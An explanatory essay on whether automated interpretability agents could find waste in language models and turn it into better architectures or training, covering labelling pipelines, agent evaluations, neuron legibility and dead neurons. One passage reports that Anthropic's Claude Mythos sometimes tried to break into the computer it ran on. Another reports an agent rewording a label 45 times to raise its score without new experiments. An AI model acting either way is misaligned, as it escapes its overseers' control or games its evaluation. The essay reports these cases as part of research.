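# Automated interpretability agents as a source of architecture and training improvements

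## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For most of the field's history, people did this work by hand, one small piece of a network at a time. An interpretability agent is an AI system that does this work instead, choosing and running its own experiments on another model's internals and revising its explanation based on the results. Researchers build these agents because skilled people are in short supply. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), human expertise has become a bottleneck.

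Suppose a company sets thousands of automated interpretability agents to inspect every part of one of its large language models and list the waste they find: units that never activate, components that repeat one another's work, and layers with more capacity than they need. Would the agents find this waste far faster than people can? Could the company use the list to make a cheaper or better model without anyone supplying a further idea?

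AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although people remain central to the work. How much "every part" of a model includes, and what it would mean for a part to be wasted, depend on how language models work.

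### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far.

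A layer has two halves, attention and a feed-forward block known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. For instance, if a surname followed a first name early in a text, a head can copy information about the surname to the next appearance of the first name.

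The MLP works on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts. The MLP's hidden units are its neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by the activation, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

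Many recent models split the MLP into many small sub-networks called experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that in such a mixture-of-experts model, a gating function (the router) sends each token to a few experts, so each token passes through only a fraction of the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. One example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 36 layers, each with 64 attention heads and 128 experts, and each token uses 4 experts per layer. The card also breaks down the parameters by component, and the last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

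| Component of gpt-oss-120b | Parameters | Share of total | In use for one token | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (experts) | 114.71 billion | 98.2% | about 3.6 billion | 70% |
| Attention | 0.96 billion | 0.8% | 0.96 billion | 19% |
| Tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | 1.16 billion | 1.0% | about 0.6 billion | 11% |
| Total | 116.83 billion | | 5.13 billion | |

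Reducing a model's memory use therefore need not reduce its computation, or vice versa. Experts that a token does not use still occupy memory (*Tying the Loop*, 2026). Deleting an expert that the router seldom picks saves memory but not computation, because each token still passes through four experts. Deleting an attention head mainly saves computation, because attention accounts for hardly any of the model's parameters but almost a fifth of those used on each token. Attention's share of the arithmetic is even larger on long texts, because heads compare tokens with one another, and parameter counts don't include that work.

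The largest open models are much bigger than this. The model card of *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers (all but one with experts), 96 heads and 896 experts, each with 3,072 neurons. If every expert layer has its own 896 experts, the model has about 82,000 experts, which contain about 250 million neurons. The card's other dimensions support this count, since they imply about 33 million parameters per expert, or 2.7 trillion in total. A person who spent one minute on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,100 years.

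### What loss measures

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower one number, the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The loss would be 1.39 if that probability were always one quarter, and zero if it were always one. Developers also measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

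OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports loss for the company's own models under the name log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45% or more. Small differences in loss can thus accompany large differences in ability. A part of a model may therefore not be waste even if removing it raises the loss by only 0.01, which is an eighth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale.

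The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the measure covers only pretraining, the long first phase when a model learns to predict text, and misses what later training adds. Scores also depend on which text is used and how the developer splits it into tokens. So a loss figure can show that a part of a model is useless for the kind of text tested, but not for other kinds.

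### Features, sparse autoencoders and ablation

Researchers looking for neurons that each represent one thing found many that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and many of them turned to features instead. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that represents something. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, so a network that uses combinations can represent many more things than it has neurons.

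This scheme works only if few features are active at once. If a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire, and "bread" seems to be present as well. The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks similarly represent more features than they have dimensions, and that they can do so because each feature is rarely active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover these patterns. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns in the process. Take the activations (1, 1, 0) from the toy model. A dictionary with one entry for each neuron needs two entries to rebuild them, whereas a dictionary that contains the "cat" pattern needs one. Training favours the second dictionary because the standard SAE minimises

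‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where h is the model's activations, ĥ the rebuilt version, zᵢ the strength of each dictionary entry, and λ a setting that fixes how heavily the use of entries counts against the result. Somebody then looks at the passages on which an entry is most active and gives it a name. Nowadays that somebody is usually a language model.

Two properties of SAEs matter when looking for waste. First, they don't capture everything in a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that replaced activations in GPT-4 with their reconstruction by an SAE with 16 million entries. The loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so a complete list of an SAE's features is far from a complete inventory of the model. Second, a feature has no parameters to itself. In the toy model, "cat"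 is spread across two neurons that also serve "chair" and "bread", so deleting it would not free up any memory.

Researchers are again disputing whether features are the right unit. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons do have one main meaning and that earlier tools had obscured it. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), describes a neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reads it as a detector of pointed objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's muzzle. In a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%, but in 2023 managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's estimate is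 roughly 90%, counting each direction of a neuron's activity separately (quoted in Mowshowitz, *I Can See Everything*, 2026). Mowshowitz warns that these percentages are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that a neuron's main meaning can ever guarantee a complete picture of what it does. The dispute matters here in practice because an engineer can remove a neuron but not a feature.

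Researchers usually find out what removing a part would do by ablation, which means overwriting the part's output with zero or its average value and seeing what changes. On the O'Reilly podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to biology, in that researchers turn a part off and see whether the model stops doing what they thought the part did. In the toy model, silencing neuron 1 reduces "cat" from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and "chair" to (0, 0, 1), and leaves "bread" unchanged. In a real model, researchers run the same held-out text with and without the part and measure the difference in loss.

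### Describing a part, measuring it, and improving on it

"Understanding" a part of a model can mean three things: describing what it does, measuring how much it matters, or knowing what would work better in its place. One example can illustrate all three. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do a kind of memory management. They seem to clear scarce space in the residual stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative.

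Most interpretability work aims to describe what the parts of a network do, as in "this neuron erases what an earlier layer wrote." Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking a network into pieces, forming a hypothesis about each piece's role, and testing the hypothesis. A hypothesis about a neuron's role can pass every test without showing whether the model needs that neuron.

To find out what removing a component does, someone has to silence it and measure the change in loss, and the result can differ from what the component's description suggests. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos, which sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. Blocking them looked like a remedy, but it made the model more aggressive, apparently because those features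 had been part of the reasoning that led it to hold back. The labels may well have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to what removal would do. One can also ablate a neuron and record the change in loss without knowing what the neuron is for.

The description and the measurement do not show what would work better. A model with a wider residual stream might not need neurons that erase things, but the extra width might use more resources than it saves. Finding out requires training a model of the other design and comparing the two. Training takes a lot of compute (gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips), so researchers try most such ideas on small models and hope that the result carries over. Barez and colleagues caution that even with a finished model, finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not mean that one can reliably control the behaviour it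 produces, and a change that works in one model may fail in another.

Sharkey and colleagues nonetheless list improvements to how models are trained and run, and to their internal mechanisms, among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and prediction. In gpt-oss, OpenAI gave each attention head a learned setting that lets it attend to no token, a remedy related to attention sinks (tokens that receive attention a head has no use for). The agents' list of waste would have to lead to changes like this repeatedly, without a person thinking of them.

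### The argument in five premises

The case that interpretability agents would become a source of better architectures and training methods rests on five premises.

1. Agents can cover a whole model reliably and cheaply. Their explanations have to hold up under further testing, and the inspection has to cost less than the improvements are worth. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which presents a system named InterpAgent, expresses the hope in its milder form: as language models improve, agents may be able to audit entire libraries of features at scales that are now impractical.

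2. Models contain waste that such inspection reveals. The waste could be dead units, which never activate on a large sample of data. It could be redundant components, whose removal costs little because other parts do the same work or can take it over. Or it could be misallocated capacity, meaning parameters or computation that would lower the loss more if the architecture or the training put them to another use. The premise requires both that the waste exists and that an agent examining the parts would recognise it.

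3. A finding can become a working change without human insight. "Layer 20 does little" is an observation. It becomes an actionable finding once it fixes a specific change to the model or its training, with a benefit that somebody can measure. The agents, or other automated systems, then have to choose the change, make it and test it themselves.

4. The gains exceed what search without explanation already finds. AI systems can also try out changes to code or architecture by the thousand and keep whatever improves a score, with no account of why it works. If that route turns up the same improvements at the same price, models still get cheaper, but interpretability deserves no credit for it.

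5. The gains are large enough to affect the balance between safety and capabilities work. Barez and colleagues note that AI safety motivates many studies of models' inner workings. The researchers behind them hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour before models grow much more powerful. If the same studies also made models markedly cheaper or stronger, they would shorten the time available for that.

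## What labelling pipelines and agents can cover, and how fast

In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. This covered the whole model, but most of the explanations were poor. Kimi K3 has about 800 times as many neurons, and the first premise requires explanations that are reliable and worth their cost.

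### The steps of a labelling pipeline

A labelling pipeline is a fixed procedure in which a language model writes a short description of each neuron or feature and a second step scores the description. A widely used one is Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi first runs the model being studied over a large body of text and records how active each neuron or feature is on every token. Parkhamchuk and Payne used 30 million tokens when they tested Delphi in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. For each neuron or feature, Delphi then picks passages on which it was active, shows them to a language model and asks what they have in common.

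The scoring step checks whether the description predicts when the unit activates. In detection, a language model acting as judge reads the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the unit. Fuzzing tests individual tokens: the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the unit was active on them.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) contains a simple example of detection. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most. It then used only the description to sort 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. Guessing would get half of them right. The average accuracy was 87% for a model designed to be easy to interpret. The paper reports this as a 43% improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model's average was about 61%.

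A high score does not guarantee a true label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that many common metrics give the same score after drastic changes to the labels. Pipelines also tend to describe a unit from its highest activations, but Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that this range accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that quite different inputs often cause the lower activations.

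A label can also predict when a neuron fires but miss how the neuron affects the model's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. It checked whether a neuron fired on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. It found faults in even the highest-confidence labels.

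*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards the word "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label describes what activates it rather than this effect, and does not mention John.

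To see how often labels fail, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's by hand. The labels were for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A good label, by their standard, covers most of the feature's activations, is short, survives attempts to break it, has clear boundaries and mentions any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

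- Seven drew the boundary in the wrong place, too wide or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about predicting the next token.
- Two were false. One of these gave "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long, such as an 89-word list of weekdays and times for a feature about formal announcements of events.

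Fifty features from one layer of one small model don't give a precise failure rate. The standard was also strict, because three of the failed labels were technically correct but unreadable. Without them, the failure rate is still 32%.

### What an agent adds

An agent repeatedly forms, tests and revises hypotheses instead of following a fixed procedure. An early example was MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024. It generated and edited images to find out what a neuron in an image model responded to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* credits that work with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and refine its hypotheses much as a researcher does.

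InterpAgent, the system presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applies the same idea to Google's Gemma-2 models. It starts from a hypothesis about a feature, perhaps one from a pipeline. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing, and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their standard deviation. The agent revises the hypothesis based on the metrics where it scored worst, and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

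The one-shot label for one feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After the loop's tests, every refined label included informal French, which was what actually activated the feature. For another feature, several unrelated hypotheses did about equally well, so the agent reported all of them and flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

The loop catches labels that are too broad more easily than labels that are too narrow. If a label is too broad, some of the 12 prompts that should activate the feature won't, and the agent will notice. But suppose a label reads "French cooking" and the feature responds to French on any subject. All 12 prompts about French cooking will activate it, and if the 12 controls are about English cooking, none of them will. The label passes although it leaves out most of what the feature responds to. InterpAgent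 can also test a feature's causal effect by turning it up or down and watching the model's output, but by default it doesn't use this test to rank labels.

In the paper's main comparison, a refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks, because the one-shot label competes against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Two of the three results are close to that figure and the third is well below it. Chance would produce a lower figure where the agent stopped early (50% after a single revision), so refinement may still have produced a real gain, as it seems to have done in the French example. A better test would compare the agent's final label with the best of several one-shot labels.

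### A score that favours simpler labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the failures they had found in Delphi. It could sample passages from the whole range of a feature's activations, write sentences meant to refute its own hypothesis, and steer the model to see how a feature affected the output. For example, it tried sentences about music videos on a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", and found that the feature was about recorded evidence. They then had the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model, describe the same 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and did the scoring.

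| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent did no better than the pipeline, and the experts did far worse than either. Nearly all of the experts' shortfall came from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model has to apply the label. On the embedding score, which numerically compares the label's meaning with that of the passages, the experts came within two points of the others.

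One feature responds to "so" in "so far". Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the human label correctly said that the feature predicts a next token related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation is that strong activations often look tidy, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A person who investigates carefully adds qualifications to cover the weaker ones. The judge then has to apply a complicated rule to short passages and makes more mistakes than it would with a simple one.

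They also suggest that the features themselves limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence description. Some of their data support this: the best label averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, but 76.7% where no token accounted for even a tenth. However, the experts' low scores are better evidence of a problem with the judge than with the features, because Delphi's simpler labels often scored well on the same features, which they shouldn't have if those features had no good short description.

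The scoring also affected how the agent worked. On one feature it reworded its label 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without running another experiment. It seldom steered the model because steering didn't raise its score, even though about 15% of the features seemed to be about output and every automated method described those wrongly. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. A company that judged thousands of agents by these scores would probably get many short, high-scoring labels that described only the strongest activations, but an engineer deciding what to delete also needs to know about the other 98%.

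### Testing agents against published research

Attention heads need different experiments because they move information between tokens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent for studying them that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The test used six tasks with previously published circuits. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent could look at a head's attention weights and translate the residual stream at any layer into the tokens it favoured. It could also replace a head's output with the output from a different prompt and see how the model's answer changed. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

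GPT-5, acting as judge, tried to match each of the agent's explanations to a published one. The agent was competitive with the human researchers, but so was a one-shot system in which Opus 4.1 interpreted a fixed batch of experimental results. Letting the system choose its own experiments brought no measurable gain, which agrees with what Parkhamchuk and Payne found for features.

The paper mainly questions whether agreement with published work is a good measure. Researchers had described one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token, and the agent disagreed. The agent may have been right, because over 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Agreement may also overstate an agent's ability, since Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial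 cues. Agents would have no such help with a model that nobody has studied, so they may do worse on it than these tests suggest.

As an alternative, the paper proposes a test that needs no human answers. If two components have the same function, one should be able to replace the other. This test would also be better than agreement with an expert for finding redundant components.

A complete survey would be harder than the results suggest. The researchers gave the agent the circuit, so it didn't have to find out which components mattered, and it explained their roles in only one task at a time. If all 93 layers of Kimi K3 have 96 attention heads each, the model has about 8,900 heads. At 14.2 calls per head, describing every head's role in one task would take about 127,000 calls, and the next task would take as many again.

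### The dispute over how legible neurons are

All this work would be easier if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that set off the dispute, Cammarata argues that neurons look like arbitrary mixtures because of flawed architectures, poor tools and a lack of imagination. Part of the evidence is a retrained version of InceptionV1, an early image model, in which almost every neuron in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also argues that many supposed mixtures are natural extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

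Cammarata's 1.7% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B are not comparable, because the models and tests differ. The first is also a percentage of whole neurons, while the second is a percentage of poles, the two directions of a neuron's activity.

The older figure counts successful predictions. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, which is 1.7%. If aₜ is a neuron's activation on token t, âₜ the value predicted from the label, and ā the average activation, the usual definition of the share captured is

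1 − Σ(aₜ − âₜ)² / Σ(aₜ − ā)²

In the older test, a label passes only if it predicts how strongly the neuron fires as well as what it fires on. The newer figure is based on a judgement of whether a pole has one main function, which is a much easier test to pass. A neuron that fires on boats could pass the newer test but fail the older one if it fires twice as strongly on "Titanic" as on "ferry", because the label "boats" doesn't predict that difference.

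Counting poles rather than neurons also changes the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each pole.

Cammarata's recent figure of 70% is for the same model, GPT-2 XL, but it still relies on the newer kind of judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one still examines and on what counts as one thing, and advises against putting too much weight on it.

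Several researchers object that the essay promises too much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and finds that several of its examples still look like mixtures. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that neurons that are harmless alone might be dangerous in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

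Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's 0.01% refers to how a model computes its answers, while Cammarata's 90% refers to how many of its parts have a name. Both can be true, because researchers could name most of a model's parts without understanding how those parts produce its answers.

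Later work supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate an MLP. Many of the transcoder's features were copies of single neurons, but it also represented many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own, so a complete list of neurons would omit them.

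### Testing the descriptions themselves

In November 2026 Cammarata's team published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more technical companion to the essay. The team had research agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and then tested the descriptions in three ways.

The first was detection. Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Accuracy depends heavily on the alternative, because a passage about boats is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about trains. Detection is also harder for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Among 10,000 passages, it will correctly select 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron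 and wrongly select 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its selections will be correct.

The second test measured whether a description captures what the model uses the neuron for. The researchers silenced a neuron, which raised the loss, and then substituted activations that the judge had predicted from the description, token by token. The predicted activations reversed 73% of the restorable increase in loss. For instance, if silencing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of that was restorable, the predictions would lower the loss by about 0.006. This is better evidence than a detection score, because a description gets credit only to the extent that its predictions lower the loss.

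For the last test, the judge wrote text to activate each neuron, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, though not necessarily everything.

The 73% applies only where neurons are highly active. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence there, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that silencing the weakest activations does little harm. Oikarinen and Weng, as described above, found that the highest range accounts for very little of a neuron's effect. These findings can both hold if most of a neuron's influence lies inside the top 3% of activations but outside the few dozen strongest. Over a million tokens, the top 3% is 30,000 tokens, whereas a pipeline may describe a neuron from only a few dozen. A pipeline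 that looks only at those few dozen would then miss most of what the neuron does.

Results like these also depend on the text used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and would like to see the same tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

### What it costs to label every neuron

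Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. A pipeline is much cheaper because it runs no experiments of its own. The table below multiplies these prices, and a pipeline's price of $0.046 per label, by the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL and by the estimated 250 million in Kimi K3.

| Price per neuron | GPT-2 XL (307,200 neurons) | Kimi K3 (about 250 million neurons) |
|---|---|---|
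| $0.046 (pipeline) | $14,000 | $11.5 million |
| $0.39 (agent, low) | $120,000 | $98 million |
| $1.70 (agent, high) | $522,000 | $425 million |

The agent's price was measured on SAE features, and neurons might cost more or less to label. SAEs aim to produce units with one meaning each, so neurons could need more experiments, although the comparison with transcoders suggests that the difference may be small, at least for strong activations. The price also depends on the model used as the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and a stronger agent might waste fewer attempts on rewording.

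Time is less of an obstacle, because agents can work on different neurons at once and so cover a large model far faster than people can. A person who spent a minute on each neuron would need about two and a half working years for GPT-2 XL. If an agent took ten minutes per neuron, 10,000 agents would finish in about five hours. The same 10,000 agents would need nearly six months for Kimi K3, and 100,000 agents would need about 17 days. On the evidence so far, though, agents cost more than a pipeline without getting better scores, and nobody has shown that the scores reflect what an engineer would need to know.

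A company could run the pipeline on every neuron and send agents only to those with poor scores or puzzling behaviour. If a tenth of Kimi K3's neurons went to agents at the lower price, the total would be about $21 million. But a simple label that describes only a neuron's strongest activations can score very well, so low scores would not reliably identify the neurons that need further study.

### From labels to waste

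Faster labelling speeds up the search for waste only where the search depends on labels, and the search for misallocated capacity hardly depends on them. If agents label a whole model and find 2,000 neurons for place names in one layer, the labels don't show whether 2,000 is too many. Finding out requires training another model, which takes just as long however fast the labelling is.

Labels could help more with finding redundant components. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, too many to test one by one. Agents could group neurons with similar labels and run experiments only within each group. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* already groups components by their descriptions, though it does so to explain a circuit. However, most labels describe what activates a neuron, not how it affects the output. Two neurons could both respond to names from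 the Bible while one promotes "John" and the other suppresses it. An engineer who merged them because their labels were similar would damage the model.

The agents would also have to search for something different from what they search for now. InterpAgent has a component that finds features on request, such as those related to Spanish, and ranks them by how strongly and specifically their activations separate Spanish prompts from others. A unit that contributed nothing would never rank at the top, whatever the request.

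Finding dead units requires no labels, and adding agents would not make it faster. A labelling pipeline records every unit's activations before a language model describes any of them, so a script can use that record to list the units that never activated.

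## Dead and barely active units

A list of silent units helps an engineer only if deleting them reduces the memory or computation the model needs without making it worse. A dead neuron is a hidden unit in the model's own MLP that never activates on a large sample of text. Deleting it saves memory, and usually computation, whenever the model runs. A dead latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary that never activates on such a sample. The model doesn't use the SAE when it serves customers' requests, so removing a dead latent doesn't reduce the resources it needs.

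### Dead latents in large SAEs

Most latents in a large SAE can be dead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the same threshold for SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. The last column below is calculated from the two papers' figures.

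| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Latents die because SAE training adjusts each latent according to what its activation contributed to the result, so a latent that stops activating gets no signal that could bring it back. To counter this, Gao and colleagues started each latent off reading the same pattern that it writes, and added a second training goal in which dead latents are trained to predict whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests, and the reconstructions were substantially worse.

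The third premise depends on successes like this one, in which a count of dead units led to a change in training with a measurable benefit. But people thought of the change, and it improved the SAE rather than GPT-4.

### Dead neurons in OPT

The best-known count of dead neurons in language models is from 2023. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero:

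activation = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the neuron's input from the residual stream, w is its weights, and b is a constant. A neuron is either on or off, so dead ones are easy to count. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal text and other material through the models and recorded which neurons were ever on. They did this on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

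In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on the text tested. Removing these neurons and their weights would shrink the MLP in such a layer to less than a third of its size without changing any output on that text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as individual words, and that a large model has more neurons in those layers than there are such patterns. Many of the live neurons there do respond to a very narrow set of inputs. One fires only on "title" and its variants, and the 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such token detectors.

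The choice of text affects how many neurons appear dead. Some OPT neurons fire only within certain ranges of positions in the input, regardless of content. A sample of short passages would make any neuron that fires only at later positions look dead.

### A neuron that fires once in a billion tokens

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that never fires in their data may respond to a pattern too rare to appear there. Suppose a neuron supplies the name of a village's only doctor and fires on average once in a billion tokens. The chance that a neuron with firing rate r never fires in N tokens is about e^(−rN). For this neuron and 20 million tokens, that is e^(−0.02), or 98%, so it would almost certainly be listed as dead.

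A longer test can rule out lower firing rates, but only in proportion to its length. If a unit fires on none of N tokens, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N. For 20 million tokens, that is one firing in 6.7 million. Ruling out a rate of one firing in a billion would take three billion tokens.

The neuron would also look like waste if judged by its effect on the average loss. Suppose it raises the probability of the right name from 0.5% to 75%. This lowers the loss on that token by 5, but if the name comes up once in a billion tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.000000005. A company whose model handles a trillion tokens a day would still need the neuron about a thousand times a day, and knowledge of rare facts is one reason to pay for a large model.

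If a neuron never activates on a large sample, that is reason to suspect it is useless, but not proof. In a ReLU model, a script can sometimes prove that a neuron can never activate. Most OPT models rescale the residual stream before each MLP, which limits the length of the neuron's input x to a maximum R. The weighted sum w·x therefore can't exceed ‖w‖R, so if the bias b is below −‖w‖R, no text can activate the neuron.

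An agent could test the remaining silent neurons in a way that a script can't, by looking at which tokens a neuron's weights favour, writing passages about them and checking whether the neuron fires. A single activation would show that the neuron isn't dead, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that it is, because the agent might never think of the text that activates it.

### Tokens that training hardly used

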